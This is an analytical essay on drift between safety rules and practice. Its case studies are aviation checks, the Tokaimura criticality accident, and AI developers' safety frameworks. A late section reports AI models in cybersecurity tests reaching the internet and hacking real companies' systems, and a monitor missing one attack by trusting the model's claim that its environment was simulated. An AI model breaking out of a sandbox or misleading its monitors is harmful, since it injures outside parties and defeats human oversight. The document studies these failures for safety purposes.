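The crash had a limited effect on other crews. Flights with no check fell from an average of 2.80% before the accident to 1.47% after the preliminary report, but partial checks did not change significantly. The combined rate of missing and partial checks was 17.66% up to the release of the final report in September 2015 and 17.58% in the three months after it. This rate did not rise steadily over the three years, as it would have if crews had been abandoning the rule during that time. The gap between rule and practice was therefore large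 and fairly stable. Any drift that produced it had mostly happened before 2013, unless some crews had never made full checks.

### How airlines observe normal flights

A flight recorder shows whether a pilot moved the controls, but not why. Airlines also use the Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA), in which a trained observer sits behind the pilots on an ordinary flight and notes what they do. LOSA grew out of work that University of Texas researchers began in 1991, after Delta Air Lines asked them to find out whether a three-day teamwork course was changing how its crews flew. According to a history published by the FAA, the analysts soon realized that existing methods gave them too little information about whether crews followed standard procedures.

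The audit's rules try to reduce pilots' reasons for behaving better when someone is watching. Klinect, Murray and colleagues (2003), in *Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)*, define the method by ten operating characteristics. Crews may refuse an observer. The observations are anonymous and confidential, and the airline cannot use them to punish anyone. Management and the pilots' association jointly sponsor the audit, and the pilots later hear the results. The US regulator's official guide for airlines, FAA's *Line Operations Safety Audits* (2006), describes the audit as voluntary and does not require an airline to share its findings.

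By 2013, observers had recorded more than 20,000 flights at more than 70 airlines. They saw the crew intentionally depart from procedure at least once on 49% of them, according to a talk by James Klinect, who runs the organization that collects the data (Werfelman 2013, *Intentionally Noncompliant*). Common examples were leaving out spoken altitude calls and doing a checklist from memory. Cord and Powell (2024), in *What Intentional Non-Compliance Tells Us About System Safety*, analyzed 700 observations from the US military's Air Mobility Command between 2019 and 2023 and found intentional departures on 40% of flights.

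Observers cannot always be sure that an error was intentional. Sometimes the crew openly discusses breaking a rule, but in other cases the observer infers intent from repetition. If a pilot misses the same altitude call four or five times in one phase of a flight, the observer records the misses as one intentional error. Klinect admits that this method is imperfect. A pilot who never learned the call properly would look the same as one who had decided it was useless.

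Crews also made more unintentional errors on flights where they intentionally departed from the rules. They averaged 2.1 such errors on flights with no intentional departure, 3.9 on flights with one, and 7.5 on flights with two or more. The number of outside difficulties, such as bad weather or awkward instructions from controllers, was about the same in each group, so harder flights do not explain the difference. But the figures don't show that breaking one rule causes other mistakes, because a tired or badly matched crew might do more of both.

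Because observers also record safe flights, the audits can show how often a departure from the rules ends badly. Most airlines tell pilots to abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, for example because the airplane is too fast or descending too steeply. Crews flew an unstable approach on 4% of the observed flights and abandoned the landing in only 3% of these cases. In 87%, they landed without incident, and in the remaining 10% they landed too far along the runway, too short or well off its center.

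In the audit, roughly one continued unstable approach in ten ended with a poor landing. That is a serious risk for something an airline does every day, but small enough that a single pilot could easily overlook it. The audit gives a better estimate of the risk than pilots or accident investigators could get from the landings they see. Pilots would see mostly the 87% and might conclude that the rule is too strict, while an investigator would see only the worst landings and might conclude that continuing an unstable approach nearly always leads to disaster.

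Some airlines had unstable approaches on fewer than 1% of flights. They typically required the airplane to be stable by 1,500 feet above the airport, which gave crews more time to correct their speed, and asked pilots who had flown an unstable approach what had happened. Cord and Powell similarly suggest treating intentional departures as a sign that something may be wrong with the process. But the staff who receive audit results often have too much other work to act on them. Klinect told his audience that they were "always fighting the latest crisis", whereas findings about ordinary flights involved no crisis. He recommended a separate review board, made up mainly of working pilots, to find problems in the data and propose solutions to management.

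The audits also don't settle the fourth test for drift. On one flight, a controller told the crew of a Boeing 777 to maintain 160 knots during the approach. The captain wanted to slow down early to make the approach stable and told his first officer to ignore the instruction. The first officer offered to set the assigned speed, but the captain insisted, and he never told the controller. A single violation like this doesn't establish drift. But if the crews of one airline regularly did the same, controllers would be spacing aircraft according to speeds that some aircraft weren't flying. An observer in the cockpit could record the crews' habit, but someone would have to ask the controllers whether they knew about it.

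## The 1999 Tokaimura accident: a limit whose reason workers did not know

On the morning of 30 September 1999, two workers at a uranium plant in Tokaimura, a village 120 km northeast of Tokyo, were pouring a uranium solution through a funnel into a steel tank. At about 10:35 they saw a blue-white flash, and radiation alarms sounded. A nuclear chain reaction had started in the tank, and it continued for about 20 hours. The authorities evacuated 161 people and advised about 310,000 to stay indoors. Both workers died, one that December and the other the following April. A third worker, in the next room, survived.

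The plant belonged to JCO, a subsidiary of Sumitomo Metal Mining that mostly processed low-enriched uranium. The crew was filling a small order for Joyo, an experimental reactor that needed more highly enriched uranium. The basic facts come from two reports. IAEA's *Report on the Preliminary Fact Finding Mission Following the Accident* (1999) is by three experts whom the International Atomic Energy Agency sent to Japan two weeks after the accident. NRC (2000) is a review in which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission looked for lessons for American plants. The NRC review counts one death because the second man was still alive when it was written. An NRC commissioner later asked for his death to be added.

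### Why both the amount and the shape mattered

When an atom of uranium-235 splits, it releases neutrons, and each of these may split another atom. Some neutrons escape through the surface of the material instead. The material reaches criticality when enough neutrons stay inside to sustain the chain reaction. Adding uranium makes a neutron more likely to hit another atom before it escapes, and so does a compact shape, which has less surface for its volume. Water around a vessel reflects some neutrons back in. The tank at Tokaimura had a jacket of cooling water, and the reaction stopped only after workers had drained the jacket.

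JCO's license therefore limited both the amount of uranium and the shape of the vessel holding it. Workers could process no more than 2.4 kg of uranium of this grade at a time, and they had to hold and mix the solution in a narrow buffer column before the next step.

The tank in which the reaction started was 45 cm across and contained about 40 liters of solution. If its bottom had been flat, the liquid would have been about 25 cm deep:

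40,000 cm³ ÷ (π × 22.5²) ≈ 25 cm

In an imaginary column 15 cm across, the same liquid would stand about 2.3 m high and have about 1.6 times the surface area. Every neutron would start within 7.5 cm of the side, and far more would escape as a result.

The uranium's grade also mattered. Natural uranium is 0.72% uranium-235, JCO's workers usually handled uranium with 3 to 5%, and the Joyo order required 18.8%. Sixteen kilograms of their usual material contained at most 0.8 kg of uranium-235, while the same weight of the Joyo material contained about 3 kg.

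### From the licensed process to the wide tank

Under the license, workers were to dissolve one batch of uranium powder in nitric acid in a special tank, pump the solution into the buffer column, and mix it by blowing nitrogen through it. They could then put a single batch into the wide precipitation tank, where ammonia turned the uranium back into a solid.

The Joyo order, however, was for the solution itself, in lots of about 40 liters. Each lot had to be uniform and contained 14.5 kg of uranium, according to *A Summary of the Report of the Criticality Accident Investigation Committee* (1999) by the Nuclear Safety Commission, which advised Japan's prime minister. That was about six times the batch limit, and the government's safety review had not examined the procedure properly. *JCO Criticality Accident* (2004), an article in Nuke Info Tokyo, the newsletter of a Japanese anti-nuclear group,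 draws on court records and adds that the plant had no equipment for producing a solution because it was built to make powder. In the 1980s, JCO had made the lots uniform by cross-blending, a slower method that combined portions of separate batches.

| Date | Change | What it saved | Protection removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Workers dissolved the powder in steel buckets | Time on each batch | The dissolution tank and its fixed route to the column |
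| 1995 | They mixed six or seven batches in the buffer column | Cross-blending | The limit of one batch |
| 1996 or 1997 | JCO put the new methods in its own manual without asking the regulator | An application that JCO expected to fail | Outside review |
| 1999 | The crew mixed the batches in the precipitation tank | An improvised pipe and awkward mixing | The narrow shape |

Richardson (2000), in *U.S. DOE Trip Report of Visit to Tokyo and Toki-mura, Japan*, dates the first change, the use of buckets, to 1986, but Nuke Info Tokyo and CEA, the French atomic energy commission, both date it to 1993. A bucket holding one batch was not dangerous in itself. But workers could carry it to any vessel in the building, whereas the licensed equipment had sent the solution to the column.

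The second change exceeded the mass limit by a factor of six or seven but was still fairly safe. According to *Criticality Accident At Fuel Fabrication Plant*, an account from a US Energy Department handbook, 45 liters of the solution would have been far from critical in the column meant for it. The license had provided defence in depth, so the column's shape still protected the workers after they abandoned the mass limit.

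Accounts differ about who approved the new manual. NRC says that the manufacturing and quality assurance divisions approved it without the safety management division, while CEA says that the operator's safety group approved the changes. *An Analysis of Tokaimura Nuclear Criticality Accident*, by Tsuchiya, Tanabe and colleagues, gives details that may explain the difference. In 1995, JCO's Safety Committee examined the workers' actual methods and declared that they carried no danger of criticality. The next year, the company revised its manual to match those methods. After a reorganization in 1992, the same manager was responsible for safety and quality, so that person may have signed for quality without the safety division reviewing the manual.

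The new manual still told workers to mix the solution in the column. On 29 September 1999 the crew instead poured four batches into the precipitation tank, and the next morning they started on three more. The reaction began as they were adding the seventh. The Nuclear Safety Commission estimates that the tank contained 16.6 kg of uranium by then, although its limit was a single batch.

The surviving worker gave one reason for using that tank. Mixing in the column required an improvised pipe, which was illegal, so the crew had to remove it whenever officials visited. The precipitation tank needed no pipe and already had a mechanical stirrer. (The regulator had carried out no inspections of the process since 1992, according to NRC, so these may have been less formal visits.)

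NRC also says that JCO was under pressure to meet the delivery schedule, but the Los Angeles Times' *Shortcomings Surface at Nuclear Site* reported three days after the accident that delivery was not due until 30 November. The workers told investigators that conditions were unpleasant and they wanted to get the job over with. New colleagues were joining the crew in October, and the workers hoped to train them from the beginning of the next round of dissolving.

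### What the crew knew

Two of the three men had never run this process, and the third had only a few months' experience of it. JCO had given the workers no training about criticality. The company had last made the solution about three years earlier. Its sales had fallen from 3.25 billion yen in 1991 to 1.72 billion in 1998, and it had cut its technical staff from 34 to 20.

The workers did have a reason to think the wide tank was safe. Tsuchiya and colleagues report that when investigators asked why they had taken such a risk, the workers answered that 16 kg had gone into the buffer column in 1995 and again in 1996. They expected no trouble from putting the same amount into another tank. Replacing the dissolution tank with a bucket had been harmless, and someone who did not know why the column was narrow would see the wide tank as just another change of container.

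Before starting work on 29 September, the crew asked an expert in JCO's management whether it was safe to mix the solution in the precipitation tank. The expert said yes, apparently thinking that they meant low-enriched uranium. No account gives the exact wording of the question, but the crew may not have mentioned the enrichment level because they didn't know that it mattered. When people who have never learned the reason for a rule ask for advice, they may leave out a fact that would change the answer.

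JCO had not taught its workers about criticality because it did not believe that a criticality accident could happen. The regulator's licensing review had also found "no possibility of criticality accident occurrence due to malfunction and other failures". That conclusion depended on workers keeping to the limits. JCO had assured the government that it would restrict the amount of material and weigh it, according to documents that a Japanese news agency obtained and the Los Angeles Times described. The belief that an accident was impossible then made it seem unnecessary to explain the limits to the workers who had to keep them.

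NRC concludes that the accident would "in all likelihood" not have happened if the operators had understood the danger. People do not always follow a rule when they know the reason for it. The pilots at Bedford, for example, presumably knew why they should check their controls but did not. But the Tokaimura crew had a strong personal interest in avoiding a chain reaction, and going back to the column would have taken little effort. They also asked for advice, which suggests that they would have listened to a warning.

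Even with training, everyone's safety would still have depended on what workers remembered. Richardson recommends that no analysis should call criticality impossible if that conclusion relies significantly on workers' actions. The Nuclear Safety Commission wanted plants to limit both the volume and the mass of solutions like this one. A narrow tank at the last stage would have protected the workers even if they knew nothing about criticality.

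### Partly drift, partly concealed amendment

Several groups relied on the licensed limits, as the first test for drift requires. The regulator required no criticality alarm, and the national plan for nuclear disasters did not cover the plant. The ambulance crew arrived without dosimeters and reportedly did not know what kind of accident it was. These groups still acted on the assumption that JCO processed one small batch at a time, so the case also meets the fourth test. It meets the second because practice moved away from the license in steps, most of which investigators could date.

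The third test is whether the new practice worked and raised no alarm. It worked inside the plant, where the 1995 and 1996 production rounds ended without an accident. But the regulator's silence did not show that the practice was acceptable. Company spokesmen told reporters that JCO had not submitted its second procedure because it knew the regulator would reject it. The workers hid the improvised pipe for a similar reason.

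Using the bucket and mixing in the column began much as drift usually does. Workers found easier methods, and the company revised the manual afterwards, as it often did. Tsuchiya and colleagues connect this with *kaizen*, the Japanese tradition of continual improvement, in which workers are expected to take the initiative. At JCO these efforts aimed at efficiency, cost and quality, and attention to safety covered only ordinary workplace accidents.

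Once JCO had put the methods in its manual, using them was no longer drift from the company's own rules. Managers had deliberately changed a safety rule, and they did so openly within the company. But JCO concealed the change from the regulator, which had to approve it and went on relying on the old version. Using the precipitation tank then broke the new manual as well as the license. Taken alone, that step was a single violation, because the crew had apparently never used the tank this way before. NRC could not establish whether senior managers at the site knew about the departures.

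### A number without its reason

Even in the last two days, the crew prepared the uranium in batches of 2.4 kg. This figure came from the license and had stayed the same through every change of method, but it now limited only the amount that went into a bucket, not how much uranium was in a vessel at one time. An inspector who watched only the weighing would have thought the crew was following the rule.

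A person who knows the reason for a rule can tell when an exception is safe. In 1995, mixing six or seven batches was reasonably safe because the column was narrow. The 1999 crew knew that the mixing had gone well, but not why it had been safe. The earlier success was good evidence that the column was safe, but they took it as evidence that the amount was safe and mixed the same amount in a different vessel.

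The operations plan for northern Iraq was left unrevised and described coordination that no longer existed. JCO, by contrast, revised its manual, which gave official support to combining several batches, a practice that was safe only in the column. No account suggests that the manual explained why the column's shape mattered. If it did not, a newcomer could have learned from it that several batches could be combined without learning why the column was essential.

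The accident cannot show what happens to a rule when the people who wrote it leave. None of the investigations established who drafted JCO's limits or whether those people had left by 1999. The staff cuts may have removed some knowledge, but the operators seem never to have received it. The expert they consulted still worked at the company and gave them the wrong answer. On the anaesthesia ward at Percy, a rule faded even though its author was there every day. To measure the effect of an author's departure, a researcher would have to compare how staff applied the same rule before and after the departure, with no change in their training.

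## AI developers' safety frameworks: three recorded gaps between text and practice

The AI developer Anthropic published its first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The major American developers promised world leaders at a 2024 summit in Seoul that they would keep to their frameworks, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks these policies. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has also required the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it.

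People inside and outside AI companies plan around these frameworks. Engineers who build safeguards need to know which evaluation results will require them. Lawmakers in California and New York have left the content of the rules largely to the companies and rely on them to do what they wrote. Neither group has anything like the flight recorder that revealed the Bedford crew's habits. Evidence of a gap between text and practice comes from insiders who talk to journalists, from the developer's own admissions, or from outsiders who compare published documents with each other. Each of the three cases below came to light in a different way.

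### The joint safety board and the test in India

Microsoft built OpenAI's GPT-4 into its search engine, Bing. In a document for the 2023 AI safety summit in the UK, Microsoft (2023) explained that the two companies had agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review of a new model before its "first release or downstream deployment". A joint Deployment Safety Board was responsible for the review, which included finding out what the model could do. The companies set up the board's processes in 2021, before any law required them to. Microsoft wrote that the companies had used the process on several models, including GPT-4.

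In 2024, reports emerged that an early version of GPT-4 had reached users in India without the board's approval. A New Yorker investigation published in April 2026 also covered the episode, drawing on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents, including memos by former OpenAI leaders Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarizes the investigation's finding that Microsoft tested GPT-4 through Bing in India in 2022 without users' knowledge. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, but Microsoft went ahead without clearance.

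This account and Microsoft's statement can both be true. The board could have reviewed GPT-4 after the test in India and before the general release in March 2023. But an official who read in 2023 that the board had reviewed GPT-4 would probably have assumed that no member of the public had used the model before the review.

The case meets the first test for drift, because two companies relied on the rule, but it does poorly on the others. The reports concern one test of one model, and nothing in them suggests that Microsoft had gradually moved away from the board. If OpenAI advised against the test, someone raised an alarm before it began. At least part of OpenAI would also have known what Microsoft was planning, so OpenAI was not acting on a false belief about its partner. On these facts, Microsoft chose to break the rule once. This conclusion depends heavily on the detail about OpenAI's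 advice, which is also the detail that makes OpenAI look best, so it would matter which company the New Yorker's sources came from.

Two other explanations are possible. Microsoft's staff may have thought that a small experiment inside an existing product did not count as a "release", in which case the companies disagreed about what the rule meant. Or the people running Bing may have been used to trying out new features on small groups of users without asking anyone, and treated GPT-4 like any other feature. The habit would then have been older than the rule, as with the Black Hawk crews' use of the wrong identification code. Messages from 2022 could settle the question if they showed whether anyone at Microsoft asked if the board needed to approve the test. The public accounts do not include any such messages.

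### The lapses Anthropic disclosed

In October 2024, Anthropic issued version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and reported its own lapses in following version 1.0, based on its first compliance review. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2024) summarizes the results, and the company's page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) lists all four lapses.

| Subject | What Anthropic did | What it changed |
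|---|---|---|
| Evaluations at three-month intervals | Finished the latest round three days late | Defined the interval more clearly and extended it to six months |
| Placeholder tasks for testing autonomy | Replaced them without amending the policy | Clarified the wording on such changes |
| Getting a model to show its full ability | Left basic techniques out of some evaluations | Began tracking these omissions |
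| A sixfold safety buffer | Relied on observation and rough predictions in one domain | Noted the problem in the new policy |

The third lapse matters because a model can fail a test it could have passed with better prompting. The missing techniques included asking the model to reason step by step and taking the best of several attempts. The buffer was a margin for further scaling, meant to keep a model from becoming dangerous before the next evaluation. Anthropic said its techniques could not yet predict such a margin with confidence.

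The company judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. It argued that the extra three days had improved the evaluations, and that the replacement tasks had measured autonomy more accurately than the placeholders. These claims are reasonable, but they come from the organization that broke the rules. The review would also have found late evaluations more easily than weak ones, because checking the dates reveals a delay, while a weak evaluation may make a dangerous model look harmless.

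Several teams depended on these rules. Anthropic names a group that assesses dangerous capabilities, another that develops safeguards for released models, and others that handle security and draft the policy. If the first group's tests underestimated a model's capabilities, the others would plan for too little danger. However, the group had disclosed the missing techniques in an internal report on the model's capabilities, so colleagues who read it could see that the tests were incomplete. Outsiders had only the published policy until October 2024.

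Quarterly evaluations would have produced only about four rounds in the policy's first year. One round finishing three days late is not enough to show a trend, and Anthropic gave no dates for the other lapses that would show whether they were growing. These are best described as lapses under a new rule that was partly unclear and partly impossible to follow, but the evidence would also fit the first few months of a drift that Anthropic caught early.

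### Amending a rule to match practice

Anthropic responded to the review partly by promising to change its practice and partly by revising its rules. For the missing techniques, it promised to track what evaluators left out, which should bring practice closer to the rule. For the other three lapses, it changed or clarified the text. The company said it had learned that it needed more flexibility in its policies and a better process for tracking compliance.

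The longer interval is the clearest case of a rule moving, since a round of evaluations that was three days late under the old policy would have been almost three months early under the new one. Anthropic's reason was that a tight deadline produces rushed, lower-quality tests. An invented calculation shows when that argument works. Suppose that a model gains a dangerous ability at a random moment between evaluations, that evaluations take place every T months, and that each has the same independent chance p of detecting the ability. If nothing else prompts a test, the average time until someone notices is:

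T/2 + T × (1 − p)/p

The average delay in detecting an ability is the average wait for the next evaluation plus the time lost to evaluations that miss it. Hurried tests every three months that detect the ability half the time would take 4.5 months on average. Careful tests every six months that detect it nine times in ten would take about 3.7 months, so the longer interval would be safer. But if the three-month tests detected it eight times in ten, they would take only 2.25 months. Anthropic's evidence was that three extra days had improved one round of tests, which doesn't show that evaluators needed three extra months.

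Anthropic published its changes and the reasons for them, whereas JCO, at Tokaimura, rewrote its manual to match its workers' shortcuts and concealed the change from the regulator. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that a spokesperson disagreed with the suggestion that the company could update the policy at any time, and pointed to a defined process. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board of directors approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to hold the company accountable.

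Anyone who follows these changes knows which rule is in force, so they do not meet the fourth test for drift. But a series of open amendments can still take a rule far from its original version, as happened with the greasing intervals at Alaska Airlines. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, and an auditor who checked only the version in force would miss how much the requirements had changed.

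Some changes tightened the rules and others loosened them. Version 2.1 added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programs, while version 2.2 narrowed the security standard by excluding attacks by sophisticated insiders. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve the outside experts who review Anthropic's risk assessments.

### What became of the requirements in version 3.0

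The largest change came in February 2026 with version 3.0, which Anthropic called a comprehensive rewrite. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company no longer commits to meeting the industry-wide standard on its own. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the July update that keeps this structure, argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe.

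The rewrite also affects the kinds of rules Anthropic broke in 2024. The company now writes that it cannot say in advance, in highly specific detail, which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and instead asks for a strong argument that the model is safe. An evaluation team that replaces a set of tasks, or relies on rough predictions about larger models, may no longer be breaking any written rule. The policy now covers scope and timing in its section on Risk Reports, documents in which Anthropic describes its models' dangers and safeguards and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risks.

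For the old requirements on tasks and buffers, the written rule therefore moved further toward practice than it had in 2024. This makes drift harder to detect, because an auditor has less to measure against when the text is loose. But readers can learn from an honest Risk Report what the company is actually doing, which they can't learn from an old promise. Such a report may still come too late for a security team that needs a year to strengthen its defenses, because the team has to know in advance what result will require stronger ones.

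Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a further reason for the change. Gallagher reports that Karnofsky thought Anthropic had been under heavy pressure to conclude that its models lacked the abilities the policy covered, though he did not believe it had made unreasonable judgments as a result. His account fits Rasmussen's model, except that here the pressure falls on the people who interpret the tests. When a positive result would stop the company's main business, evaluators can meet every deadline and still lean toward the convenient reading of an unclear result. Removing the automatic pause reduces that pressure but also removes the protection the pause was meant to provide.

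In the same month, Anthropic did more than its rule required. Its policy at the time required a written case about the risk of sabotage for any model that could do enough AI research on its own. Anthropic concluded that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed that threshold, but admitted that the possibility that it had was becoming difficult to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. It still published a sabotage report, as it had promised when it launched the previous model.

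Later evidence about compliance is less detailed than the 2024 review. As of May 2026, Anthropic's page of updates contains no second list of lapses. The company reports there that it had achieved two of its published safety goals by April, including launching a set of ambitious research projects. It also describes a new way for employees to ask informally whether something might violate the policy. This could help with drift in particular, since someone who notices a small change in how colleagues work may be reluctant to report it as a violation.

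Critics object that a company should not be able to release itself from its promises. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee replies that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions expressly said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The employee concedes that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself. Readers who had that impression were relying on a firmer rule than the text contained, and a clearly announced amendment would correct them only if they heard about it.

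Anthropic complies with SB 53 through its Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the policy, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached to them. A legislator who had read only the Responsible Scaling Policy could easily believe that California was enforcing the policy's more detailed promises.

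### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two danger levels, High and Critical. On 5 February 2026, the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and for the first time treated a model as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI wasn't certain that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out.

A table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the risks of a model at this level in one column and lists the required safeguards in the next. These include protection against misalignment, where a model acts against its developers' intentions, whenever the company uses such a model internally on a large scale. The safeguards column mentions no further condition, but the risk column describes how a model could escape OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without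 human direction.

In the safety report that accompanied the release, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording of this table was ambiguous and could suggest that every model at this level needed the safeguards before large-scale internal use. It said it had meant to require them only for models that also had long-range autonomy, and it promised to clarify this in future versions.

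*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore possibly SB 53. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. A spokesperson said the model had been through its full testing process and had not shown long-range autonomy in substitute tests or in the judgment of internal experts. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that if the rule had been unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. California's attorney general would not say whether his office was investigating.

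For five months, OpenAI had been monitoring its own staff's use of Codex models, and it said the results suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex had a low propensity for misalignment. But OpenAI reviewed the model's actions after they happened, so the monitoring could not stop them. OpenAI acknowledged that this would not be adequate for the formal safeguards report that the framework calls for. The two sides therefore mostly agreed about what OpenAI had done but disagreed about whether the rule required more.

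### What the rule meant

OpenAI's reading has some support in the text. Protection against misalignment makes sense only for the risk of a model escaping control, and the table describes that risk as arising together with autonomy. Under a second table, OpenAI may require a report on misalignment safeguards if a model has long-range autonomy and is also High in some category. That provision would add little for cybersecurity if every High model already needed the safeguards.

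The case against it is somewhat stronger. The requirement already has one condition, large-scale internal use, and its drafters could have added another in the same line. The framework also lists a lack of autonomy among the arguments OpenAI can use to show that its safeguards are sufficient. This suggests that OpenAI should address autonomy in the safeguards report, with evidence, rather than use it to decide whether a report is needed. If so, OpenAI could perhaps have satisfied the rule by making much the same argument in a report.

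The wording was less clear than critics claimed, though. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a mostly critical review from April 2025, concluded that a High rating in cybersecurity would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards, but called the framework unclear on this point and said that long-range autonomy might turn out to be the deciding factor. The reviewer had no reason to help OpenAI and noticed the problem ten months before the dispute. This supports the claim that the text was ambiguous, but it also shows that a careful reader could have found the ambiguity long before the model was ready.

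OpenAI treated uncertainty very differently in cybersecurity and autonomy. It rated the model High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of ability. For autonomy, it relied on not having seen evidence of the ability, although it admitted it had no robust way to measure it. Its safety report contains evidence on both sides. The model failed every challenge in an outside test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. But the company's own exercises suggested improved autonomy over long tasks, and a US government team saw the model continue to make progress after tens of hours of work. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cybersecurity, its own reading of the rule might also have required the safeguards.

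Practical drift is the least likely explanation for this gap. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach the level at which the requirement applied, so OpenAI had no earlier practice of meeting it to drift from, and the alarm came within days of the release. Others, including the state of California since January, had been relying on the written rule, but one developer's first use of a rule cannot show the slow change that the second test requires.

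The public record, including the note in the safety report, is consistent with two explanations. OpenAI's staff may have worked from the narrower meaning since April 2025 without noticing that the text was broader, which would be a drafting mistake. Or they may have discovered shortly before the release that they had not met a requirement, and then chosen a reading that excused them. Drafts of the table or minutes of the Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that oversees the framework, could show what the authors intended and when someone first noticed the problem.

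Gallagher points out that nobody outside the company had the authority to settle the meaning before the release. A court could settle it afterwards. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, but according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the suit concerns an incident that July, in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment.

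By then the Midas Project had made a further complaint. Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026), a Romanian report from September, says that OpenAI had published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May. Each new model should receive a risk level from one to three under this framework in each of four categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had published no such levels for a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI answered that it was complying with the law, that the Preparedness Framework remained the basis of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices matched regulatory requirements.

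If the complaint is accurate, omitting the levels from three releases in a row looks more like a settled practice than a single lapse. But the levels were apparently missing from the first release onward, so this case again shows no sign of a gradual departure. OpenAI may have assigned the levels and kept them private, or it may never have assigned them. Outsiders who expected to learn from the second framework how OpenAI rated the risk of losing control of a model cannot tell which.

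## The 2026 failures to isolate AI tests from the internet

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta both said that their own models had hacked real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A New York Times report reprinted in the Indian newspaper DT Next also names Google. Neither article explains what isolation Meta and Google had arranged, who was responsible for it or how long it had been failing, so the four tests for drift cannot show whether drift occurred at either company. Anthropic and OpenAI have published much more detail.

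To find out how well a model can attack computers, developers have it attack practice targets. They switch off the safeguards that normally block such work, because otherwise they would be measuring the safeguards instead of the model. The main protection left is the sandbox, a closed computing environment that should have no route to outside systems, so evaluators are relying on whoever built it.

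### An open connection in Anthropic's tests

Irregular, an outside company, builds and helps run some of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. In a typical exercise, the model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's prompts stated that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner" and says that neither side knew about the connection.

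Anthropic started looking for such cases on 23 July because of OpenAI's disclosure, and it stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. Claude Opus 4.7 got into a real company's database, which held several hundred rows of data. The company had the same name as the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran. An internal research model broke into a third company's application and stopped after concluding that the target was real. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July and contacted the victims. The two victims it could reach had not noticed anything.

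The earliest of these runs dated from April, but a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, had occurred in January. Anthropic's staff found it in August in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed, while they were collecting records for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Irregular had built all four tests. At least some of them had been open to the internet for about six months before anyone noticed, and Anthropic noticed only because a competitor had announced a similar failure.

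Each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so a person watching live would have had time to intervene. Anthropic did monitor some high-risk tests in real time, but in general it ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. An invented sampling rate shows how easily such a review could miss the problem. The three incidents found in July involved six runs. If reviewers had picked 1% of all runs at random, the chance that they picked at least one of the six would have been:

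1 − 0.99^6 ≈ 0.06

With a 10% sample, the chance would have been about 47%, and a reviewer would still have had to recognize what had happened. When Anthropic later tried some of its new monitors on the old transcripts, one type missed the Mythos 5 attack because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated. Testing the connection before the run would have been far easier. An engineer who tried to reach a public website from a test machine would have found the fault at once.

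### What Anthropic and Irregular expected of each other

Anthropic lists several checks that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely: testing every route to the internet before the evaluations began, watching the logs as the tests ran, and having both companies read the transcripts more thoroughly. When two organizations can each make the same check, each may assume the other has done it. This may have happened here, but no published account shows what Irregular's engineers believed. Irregular has been conducting its own investigation.

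Anthropic calls the cause both a "misunderstanding" and a "misconfiguration", which could describe different mistakes. Irregular's engineers may have thought that a test was supposed to have internet access, a misunderstanding that a clearer agreement would prevent. Or both companies may have wanted the test isolated from the internet and somebody chose the wrong setting, an error that only an inspection would catch.

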